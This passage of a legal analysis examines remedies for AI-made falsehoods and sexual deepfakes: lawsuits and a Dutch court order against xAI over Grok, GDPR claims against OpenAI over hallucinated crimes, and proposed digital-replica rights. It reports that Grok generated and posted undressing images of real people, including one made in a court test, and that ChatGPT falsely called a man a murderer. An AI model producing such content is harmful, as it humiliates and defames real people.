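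On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI's delay in suing suggested it faced no irreparable harm, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Four weeks later, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

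xAI's point about consent is a fair one, and legislators could meet it by exempting adults who agree to their own picture. The point about safeguards is harder. Without a safe harbour, a company pays even when a determined user gets past good filters, but a loose safe harbour would protect companies that install weak filters and call them reasonable.

| Law | Who is liable | Who enforces it | Does it reach the toolmaker? |
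|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, offence | Whoever knowingly publishes | Federal prosecutors | Only if it knew of the image |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | Federal Trade Commission | Only if it also runs a platform |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | People who knowingly share, or make in order to share | The victim | Probably not |
| California Civil Code, section 1708.86 | People who create and share, or share | The victim | Possibly; a pending case tests this |
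| English creation offences | Whoever creates or requests | Prosecutors | Probably not |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Whoever owns or controls the tool | The victim and the state | Yes, but on hold |

### The lawsuits against xAI

No American court seems to have decided yet whether xAI is liable for Grok's images. None seems to have ordered the company to stop making them either, though a court in Amsterdam has. The plaintiffs rely on several legal theories.

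One argument is that Grok itself, and therefore its owner, made and published the images. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which says that X users asked Grok to alter a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok's account posted versions in lingerie and without the hijab. She says that when she reported them, X hid some from her but left them visible to everyone else. Her first claim uses California's section 1708.86, which allows damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation without proof of loss, and up to $250,000 for malice. She argues that a user only requests material, whereas xAI's system produces it, which would also help her if xAI invokes Section 230. The California statute concerns nudity and sexual conduct,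 so it may not cover the lingerie pictures.

A second theory treats Grok as a defective product. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political strategist who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January. She alleges that users had Grok alter a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, Newsday reported. Her claims include defective design, defective marketing and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Al-Khatahtbeh also alleges design and marketing defects, and lists safeguards she says are standard in the industry, such as filters on the system's output.

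The product theory has a major advantage over the privacy torts and defamation because a plaintiff has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, not that anyone at xAI knew about her picture. She also does not need to be a customer, since courts have long let bystanders sue over defective products. But courts disagree about whether software is a product, and judges may hesitate to extend product liability to humiliation, however severe, because it developed for physical injuries and property damage.

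Children have further legal options. In July, the Tennessee teenagers' class action added two plaintiffs and a new defendant, Stability AI, which also develops image models (Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs' claims rest partly on Masha's Law, which lets people sue over sexual exploitation they suffered as minors, and on a federal trafficking statute, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026). Masha's Law sets minimum damages of $150,000. Two Arkansas families have filed similar suits. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs prove that, it would be much harder for xAI to blame its users.

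*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued the companies on 23 November. They allege that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also alleges that the companies told consumers they were safe from abuse. He is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer protection law. The state does not have to prove that any individual woman suffered a loss, but misleading customers is a different wrong from what happened to the women in the pictures.

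So far, judges have mostly ruled on procedure. A New York federal judge denied St. Clair emergency relief in January and later sent her case to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she challenged it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Judge Casey Pitts let four adults keep their proposed class action in California. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI argued that three of the four had accepted this by clicking "Got it" on a notice. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which screen anyone saw. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to have used X. Pitts also let the plaintiffs keep their names out of the case, which may affect whether other victims sue, since a public lawsuit over a sexual image can draw more attention to it.

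xAI blames its users, telling the Associated Press that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok and that people who try to create them should face prosecution. In July it sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Users who set out to abuse someone are to blame, but that does not rebut the design claim. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse, and by early January xAI could not have been unaware of this misuse.

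## Can data protection law make AI companies correct or delete what they say?

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to keep information about people accurate and to correct or erase what is wrong. No regulator or court there seems to have used it yet to make a company fix a chatbot's false statement about someone. The GDPR has done more against fake images. In March 2026 an Amsterdam judge relied on it to forbid Grok from generating fake images that undress people who live in the Netherlands.

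The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the UK kept a very similar law after Brexit. Both laws cover foreign companies that offer services to people in these countries, so they can apply to an American developer with no European office.

### Is a false statement about someone personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information does not have to be true, since the GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper, the EU's Court of Justice held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments.

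Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life, so it was clearly about him.

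Some lawyers still doubt that every hallucination falls under data protection law. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that it depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The distinction is sensible when a user asks for a crime story about a named neighbour, because nobody learns anything about the neighbour from an obvious story. It does not help OpenAI with Holmen, who asked a factual question and got an answer written as a biography. The distinction matters less for pictures, because a fake nude uses a real woman's face whether or not anyone believes the body is hers.

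If the output is personal data, the victim does not have to show that anyone else read it, as they would in a defamation case. Holmen typed the question himself, so an American court would ask who else had seen the answer. Under the GDPR, the company's duties begin when it processes the data.

### What a victim can demand

| GDPR article | What it requires or allows | Main difficulty with AI output |
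|---|---|---|
| 5 (accuracy) | The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | The standard depends on what the company uses the data for |
| 16 (rectification) | The victim can have inaccurate data corrected | A model has no single record to correct |
| 17 (erasure) | The victim can have data deleted, for example if the company had no right to process them | There is an exception for freedom of expression |
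| 82 (compensation) | The victim can claim for financial loss or for distress | The victim must prove the damage |
| 83 (fines) | A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The money does not go to the victim |

A company normally has one month to answer a request, or up to three if it is complex. If the company refuses, the victim can complain to a national regulator for free or sue in the country where he or she lives. The company must be able to show that it complied with the accuracy rule. In a claim for compensation, the Court of Justice presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise, whereas a claimant under the German personality right must prove negligence.

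What the accuracy rule requires of a chatbot is less clear. A developer might argue that its product exists to write plausible text, not to keep biographical records. In 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators cooperate, accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to produce accurate facts. But it thought that users were likely to take a chatbot's answers about people as accurate, and that warnings were not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. These views were preliminary, but they give a general disclaimer less weight than the Georgia court gave OpenAI's in *Walters*.

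How much a victim must prove is also uncertain. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that people who want a search engine to drop a link must show that the linked information is manifestly inaccurate, but need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to a rule this favorable, because it produced the statement itself rather than linking to someone else's. A man falsely called a criminal should meet even the search engine standard by sending a clean criminal record certificate.

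The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the GDPR does not itself entitle victims to a court order against future violations, but that national law may provide one. Victims therefore depend on national procedure, which worked well in the Netherlands.

### Correcting a fact that has no record

A hospital can correct a wrong date of birth by editing the patient's file, but a language model doesn't keep a file on each person. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and each weight can affect answers on many subjects. The model has no separate entry for Holmen's criminal record that an engineer could find and change.

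The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how the regulator closed a complaint by a person who had asked OpenAI for a copy of everything it had used about them. OpenAI replied that its training data are unstructured and not indexed by person. It could search for a particular identifier, such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's, but it said such a search could not find every passage that mentioned them.

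Companies can deal with a false statement in three main ways. The quickest is an output filter, which blocks certain questions or answers. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it reached a few particular names, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI. Filtering a name blocks the false statement, but also every true statement about that person and anyone who shares the name. The filter may also miss a nickname or a misspelling. Strictly speaking, it doesn't fulfil a right to accurate data, because it blocks the false statement without correcting it.

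The second way is retrieval, where the system looks up current sources and bases its answer on them. This seems to have worked for Holmen, since ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. But Popchanovska and colleagues point out that the method depends heavily on the quality, coverage and timeliness of the sources. The system will find little about someone who rarely appears online. It can also misread good sources, as Google's AI Overviews did with MacIsaac and Keene.

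Changing the weights is the most thorough of the three and the hardest. No company will retrain a large model from scratch for one person. A company can instead fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on selected examples, and researchers have found ways to edit single facts. But an edit may not carry over to differently phrased questions, and many edits together can damage the model's other answers. Leaving a person's data out of future training, which OpenAI offered the complainant in the Irish case, protects privacy but could make hallucinations worse, because the model would have less information about that person to draw on.

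The duty to take "every reasonable step" probably does not require full retraining, but it should require a company to block the specific allegation at once and then check that the system gives correct answers from reliable sources. In 2024 OpenAI said it could not suppress one false detail about a man without suppressing everything about him. That claim is harder to accept now, because a company can have a second model compare each answer about him with a list of known falsehoods. A deployer can do this without access to the model's weights.

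### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Regulators disagree about whether a trained model stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a paper that a language model does not, because it holds fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, which lack the link to an individual that makes information personal. On this view, victims could ask for correction of a system's inputs and outputs but not of the model itself, and another company could lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully.

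In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract those data by querying it. If a model fails this test, regulators may order changes and, in serious cases, require the developer to erase it.

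The evidence seems to favour the Board's view, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce names, email addresses and telephone numbers from their training data. Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model's weights do not store copies of the training pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because the models reproduced them almost word for word in response to simple requests.

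The dispute matters to developers, who might have to withdraw a model they trained unlawfully, and to anyone who downloads a free model and might then be holding strangers' data. It matters less to someone in Holmen's position, because both sides accept that the GDPR covers the output. The Board's test also concerns data that went into training, and presumably no training document called him a murderer. The model may contain his name and home town, but the false accusation appears only when the system writes its answer.

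### The noyb complaints against OpenAI

Most of the pressure on chatbot companies over accuracy has come from noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused his request to correct or delete the date. A date of birth makes a good test case because the true answer is not open to dispute.

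The complaint then moved from the Austrian regulator to the Irish one. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's EU office is in Dublin. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. In January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. It was still pending in late 2025, and no decision seems to have followed.

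Holmen's case took the same route. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's regulator accusing OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule. The group wants OpenAI to be made to erase the false statements about Holmen and adjust its model so that it stops producing such errors. The Irish regulator had taken over the case by the end of June. It was still open in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it, whereas the court in Aachen took less than a month to protect the German doctor.

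The Dutch complainant who asked for a copy of their training data in June 2023 got a reply from OpenAI in October 2024, three weeks after the Irish regulator first wrote to the company. Much of the earlier delay came from passing the complaint from one office to another. The regulator closed the file almost two years after the first request, treating the dispute as settled because the complainant, who had earlier said they were still dissatisfied, did not answer its last message.

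Companies have also objected that noyb invents disputes. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board made that objection harder to use, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026). Belgium's regulator had dismissed a complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner because noyb, not the individual it represented, was clearly behind it, and the Board overturned the dismissal. This helps ordinary victims, few of whom would pursue OpenAI through three regulators alone.

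### The fate of the Italian fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted fastest, temporarily banning ChatGPT in March 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

The court decided only that the Garante had lost the power to act. Ireland had recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as OpenAI's EU office in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante sent Ireland the part of the case it considered ongoing and kept the breaches it considered finished. The judge held that the Garante should have sent the whole case, because it had not yet made a final decision when Ireland recognised the subsidiary. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection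 Authority's order*, 2026). No appeal by the Garante seems to be public.

Ireland's regulator may not be able to punish OpenAI for what it did in the first months after launching ChatGPT. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that a regulator's power comes from the company having an office in its country, and that OpenAI had no office in Ireland at the launch. If the article is right, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did in those months. The article applies the Rome court's reasoning to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating, and finds that DeepSeek could defeat a fine by opening an EU office a month beforehand. The objection is convincing, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle it.

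The fine would not have helped Holmen in any case, because none of the five charges against OpenAI was about false statements. The charges were failing to report a data breach, having no legal basis for training, providing poor privacy information, lacking age checks and not running an earlier information campaign.

Regulators have achieved more by negotiating. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced on 4 December that several companies had promised not to train AI on private messages. But these concessions concern the data that goes into a model rather than its output. The Commission's *Responsible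 Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of supervising AI, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

### Who is the controller?

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Several parties can be controllers of the same data. A developer decides what to train a model on, and a deployer decides to let the public ask it about people. When one company does both, as Google does with AI Overviews, a victim does not have to separate the two roles.

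The user who asks for a fake may be a controller too, but the GDPR exempts individuals who process data in a purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. The GDPR may therefore not apply to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone, but it does apply if he posts the image on X. It is less clear whether the exemption covers sending it to a few friends. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such private processing, so an app's developer cannot rely on its customers' exemption.

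In December 2025 the Court of Justice extended the duties of platforms in *Russmedia*. In 2018 someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian website falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award.

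The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser because it published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes and its terms allowed it to copy, change and pass on whatever people posted. Although the advertisement's content was false, the court treated it as data about the woman's sex life, which has extra protection. Before publishing such an advertisement, a site must check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. It cannot defend itself by arguing that it only hosted the material.

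The ruling seems to cover many intimate fakes, but it concerned a marketplace for advertisements, and it is unclear how far it applies to social networks. It may also stop people from posting anonymously when they have good reasons to, because a site cannot check who is in a picture without knowing who posted it. This loss of anonymity seems acceptable for sexual pictures of real people, but less so if courts extend the duty to posts about someone's politics or health, which the GDPR protects in the same way.

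### The Amsterdam order against Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February 2026 demanding that Grok stop undressing people. It got no answer and went to court. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly given the harm. Seven weeks after the letter, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) granted its claims almost in full.

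The court identified the controllers from the companies' own privacy policies. xAI's policy named xAI as controller for people in the Netherlands, and X's policy named its Irish company. People can sue a controller in the country where they live, so the Dutch court could hear the case. The judge held in a few sentences that images undressing real people without their consent violate the GDPR. For the foundation's second claim, over child abuse material, the judge relied on the general Dutch law of civil wrongs, because such pictures may show children who do not exist and the GDPR protects only real people.

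No victim had to appear in court, because Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect the similar interests of other people. Offlimits sought no damages and acted in the public interest, so the judge applied a lighter version of the requirements for such suits and did not make it name or count its supporters. Sparing victims of intimate fakes a court appearance removes one of the main reasons they stay silent.

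The companies agreed that Grok should not make such images. They argued that they had already stopped it with new safeguards on 4 and 20 January, and rejected any suggestion that it was still possible. The judge found several problems with this account:

- The companies also argued that no safeguard could be completely reliable, which is hard to reconcile with a flat denial.
- The January measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the separate app.
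- On 9 March, the day the companies repeated their denial, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and got a video of him undressing. Grok had not checked whether he consented.
- The companies had repeated the foundation's requests and reported that Grok on X refused them. But they had never tested requests that specified a minor's age, because the law forbids it.

The companies had to show that their safeguards worked, so the judge required only reasonable doubt about them, not proof that Grok was still producing these images in large numbers. One successful test by a small foundation therefore outweighed the companies' general assurances. This standard is demanding, since a determined tester can get past almost any filter, but it is sensible because only the companies know how their filters work and how often they fail.

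xAI's defence was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that an order to stop does not depend on whether xAI is liable alongside the user. xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that the court found the companies to be contributing to unlawful behaviour. The judge did write this, but only as something sufficiently plausible for an interim order. A victim who wanted damages would have to prove it in a full trial.

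| Company | Role | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Developer of Grok | Not to make or distribute undressing images of Dutch residents without their express consent, nor child abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company (Ireland) | Runs X in Europe | Not to offer Grok on X while xAI breaches either ban |
| X Corp. (US) | Runs X elsewhere | Not to offer Grok on X while xAI breaches the ban on undressing images |

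Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million, and must tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The separate orders are useful because X has to take Grok off its platform if xAI fails to repair it. X had not argued that it filtered images more strictly than Grok did, so the judge saw no reason to treat X more leniently.

The order bans undressing images only of people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) claims that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. This interpretation is not part of the order, but it is probably right in practice, because xAI can comply only by finding out who lives in the Netherlands or by blocking such images of everyone, and the second is much easier.

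The order would also meet one of xAI's objections to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, since it allows images of people who have expressly consented. It is wider than the US Take It Down Act because it covers partial undressing. However, the penalties stop growing after 100 days, and the €10 million maximum may not deter companies of this size for long. The judge did not discuss *Russmedia*, so Jahangir's view that the court applied that case's logic is an interpretation. No appeal seems to have become public, and the four-week Dutch deadline for one has passed. The companies could still seek a different outcome in full proceedings.

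### Where data protection falls short

The Amsterdam case went quickly because it avoided the regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises most of the large American AI companies, opened its own investigation of Grok in February 2026 and does not seem to have announced a result. The public's contacts with the Commission rose by 45% in 2025, and in early 2026 they were 60% above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). Much of the increase comes from people using language models to write their complaints. Court is the better option for anyone who needs a false statement removed within weeks, if the national procedure allows it and they can pay or find a group to act for them. Offlimits had support from a victims' fund, and the companies had to pay only €2,226.57 towards Offlimits's costs.

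Compensation is usually small. Since 2023 the Court of Justice has held that people can be compensated for distress, however minor, but not for a breach of the rules alone. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of a phone number in a data leak. Someone whom a chatbot has called a child murderer should get far more, but would still have to show how the statement harmed him. Holmen feared that somebody might read the statement and believe it, and that fear could count as harm if it is well founded.

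The GDPR protects only living individuals, so it would not have helped the Munich publisher or Campact, which relied on the German personality right. It would not help a dead man's family either, although individual countries may extend protection to the dead.

Data protection law also leaves room for journalism. Each EU country has to balance data protection against freedom of expression, and most exempt the press from many of the rules, so a victim usually has to use defamation law against a newspaper. In 2008 the Court of Justice defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, but in 2014 it did not think that Google's search engine qualified. A chatbot has an even weaker claim because it answers one person's question privately. The right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression, which matters most when the statement is true. For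 example, a minister can have a false conviction removed from a chatbot's answers, but should not be able to remove a real one that voters still have reason to know about.

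## Would a new right over digital replicas work better?

A new right would help most people whose face or voice somebody copies convincingly, because it would protect private individuals as well as celebrities and push platforms to remove the copies. It would not help people when an AI system writes falsehoods about them. The two leading models are the NO FAKES bill in the US Congress and an amendment to Denmark's Copyright Act. Neither seems to be in force as of early December 2026.

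Both are part of a wider trend. Abbas and colleagues sort the world's measures on harmful online information into six types. Bans on falsehoods and criminal laws remain among the most common, but since 2023 new measures have increasingly set rules for platforms, required content to carry a record of its origin, or given victims their own rights.

### Where the two proposals stand

The NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) Act has had four versions since 2023, the latest introduced in both chambers on 20 May 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved that version unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. S&P Global (2026) reported that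 Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms back the bill.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was worried about how it would affect AI images like those President Trump shares and satire from sites like The Onion. Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate does not seem to have passed it since, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

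Denmark announced its plan in the summer of 2025. Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices* reported that the governing coalition and six opposition parties, with over 80% of the seats in parliament, supported it. The government planned to start on 31 March 2026, then on 1 July, but missed both dates. The European Commission, which reviews some draft national rules, sent comments on 3 February, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

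Denmark's new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). She hopes it will take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), which also reports that somebody had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. Parliament does not seem to have passed the bill yet.

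A Dutch draft published for consultation in late 2025 would add a similar right to the law that protects performers and record producers. It does not seem to have been enacted either.

### Who would hold the American right, and for how long?

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the committee approved, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as that person. It must also show a performance or appearance that never happened, or materially change one that did. The definition excludes cartoons. The Act would protect the union leader who was faked urging members to reject his own deal, even though the fake wasn't used to sell anything.

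The right is a form of property, but people cannot sell theirs while they are alive. Creditors cannot take it, even in bankruptcy. (In 2006 Ron Goldman's father, who had won a civil judgment against O.J. Simpson over his son's killing, asked a California court for Simpson's publicity rights, and the judge refused.) The holder can license the right, exclusively or not, for up to ten years at a time. The licence must be in writing and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A child's licence can last at most five years, needs a court's approval and ends when the child turns 18.

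These limits do not apply if a collective bargaining agreement covers digital replicas. A replica made under a licence can stay in use on the same terms after the licence expires. A film extra who gave a studio a scan of her face could therefore stop the studio from putting her in new films after ten years, but probably not from showing the old ones.

After death, the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. Keeping an old film or recording on sale is enough. Olivia de Havilland died in 2020, so her heirs could probably control replicas of her until 2090 if her films remain on sale. A schoolteacher's children would usually lose control after ten years.

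### Makers, toolmakers and hosts

The proposed law would hold people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not for creating one and keeping it private. Individuals and most companies would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A small business that bought a cloned voice in good faith would therefore owe nothing, whereas in Berlin it might owe a licence fee. The minimum award would be $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against most companies. Victims could instead claim their losses plus the defendant's profits if those came to more. Winning claimants would also recover legal fees, which would matter a lot to someone with no commercial loss.

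Under the bill, a toolmaker is liable only if it knowingly supplies a product that is primarily designed to replicate a "specifically identified individual" without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. This rule resembles the one in Tennessee's ELVIS Act and would probably cover the same tools, but the bill also includes an express safe harbour for tools the rule doesn't cover.

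The outcome is harder to predict when a chatbot posts fakes itself, as Grok did on X. xAI would have made the replicas public, but it could argue that it had only supplied a tool, or that it had not known about a particular picture. X could argue that the pictures appeared at a user's direction. If so, it would be liable only after a complaint.

The bill would count as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not claim that section's immunity against claims under the bill. The disagreement between appeals courts over state publicity laws would not matter for those claims.

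### Notice and removal

The removal procedure closely follows the one that American copyright law has used since 1998. A site that mainly shows users' uploads must register an agent to receive complaints. The complainant identifies the person copied and the material, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To stay protected from liability, the site must remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The Take It Down Act sets a firmer deadline of 48 hours, but only for intimate images.

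An upload site must also remove identical copies that people post later. It finds them with digital fingerprints, codes that software calculates from a file. This would save victims from reporting the same video repeatedly, though a slightly edited copy might get past some fingerprinting systems.

This procedure would have helped David Taylor-Robinson in an American case. TikTok would have had a strong reason to act on his first complaint, because a platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply can owe up to $750,000 for one video. He could also have asked a court clerk for a subpoena requiring TikTok to identify the account holder. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first reviewing the claim's merits. Such subpoenas would help identify fraudsters, but they would also expose anonymous satirists.

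Someone whose post is removed can send a counter-notice. Blackburn's office presents this step, added in 2026, as a protection for free speech in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. But the person must sign by hand in front of a notary, give contact details, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and accept that the complainant can sue in federal court. The platform may then restore the post after at least 14 days, but does not have to. The complainant needs no notary and makes a sworn statement only when acting on someone else's behalf.

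Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a replica is unauthorised, or that no exception applies, owes at least $25,000 for each notice. A sender who fails to consider the question in good faith is treated as having known the claim was false. This improves on copyright law, under which people have rarely won damages for false notices.

### What the American bill leaves free

The exceptions cover news and sports reporting, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. They do not cover sexually explicit replicas. As in Tennessee, a biographical drama may invent scenes if it does not give the false impression that the person really took part. The makers of the de Havilland series could therefore probably have used a replica of her. A disclaimer alone is not a defence.

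Fame affects one defense. A defendant is not liable for a "purely coincidental" resemblance to someone who is not publicly known, or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. In a case like the one in Chengdu over the "Meng Shuai" voice, the company would probably have to prove the coincidence, and its training records would be the obvious evidence. If it succeeded, a voice actor unknown to the public would lose. Google could not use this defense against David Greene, the former NPR host, because he is well known. It could still deny that it had copied him or had known of any copying.

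### Denmark's shorter version

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes a Danish proposal that would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, including appearance and voice, and would protect performers against such imitations of their performances. Both protections are based on consent.

The general protection also covers foreigners, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). A British professor whose own country has no image right could therefore rely on it against fakes shared in Denmark. Under the 2025 draft, the protection lasted for 50 years after death, even if the heirs did not use the likeness commercially.

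That draft exempted imitations that were mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of society or the powerful, unless they were misinformation that seriously threatened other people's rights or important interests. This limit could help against a fake robocall presented as a joke, but it also requires judges to decide which political satire is misinformation. According to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026), the October bill is also meant to leave room for satire.

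Denmark has little freedom to write its own removal procedure, because the EU's Digital Services Act already sets one. But it can make sharing the imitation illegal, so that a platform that ignores a precise complaint risks losing its exemption from liability for hosted content. The EU rules also better protect the person whose post is removed, because the platform must give reasons and the person can challenge the decision free of charge, without visiting a notary.

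| | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone | Everyone, with a separate rule for performers |
| After death | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |
| Private creation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Toolmakers | Liable for tools aimed at a particular person | No specific rule |
| Platforms | Remove on notice, including later identical copies | Digital Services Act |
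| Money | Fixed minimum sums, or losses and profits | Ordinary damages, it seems |

The main weakness of the Danish version is that it sets no fixed sums for compensation. A teacher humiliated by a realistic video could get it taken down but might receive little for the harm already done.

### Should a face be property?

Blackburn describes her bill as creating an "intellectual property right in every American's voice and visual likeness". The RIAA, the recording industry's trade association, supports it in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The commercial argument, which persuaded the court in the 1953 baseball card case, is that a record label will pay more for an exclusive licence if it can enforce the licence against rivals. The bill lets labels with exclusive contracts sue over replicas of their artists, as Tennessee does. Performers may also want to provide for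 their families. James Earl Jones, the original voice of Darth Vader, agreed before his death to let Lucasfilm recreate his voice with AI.

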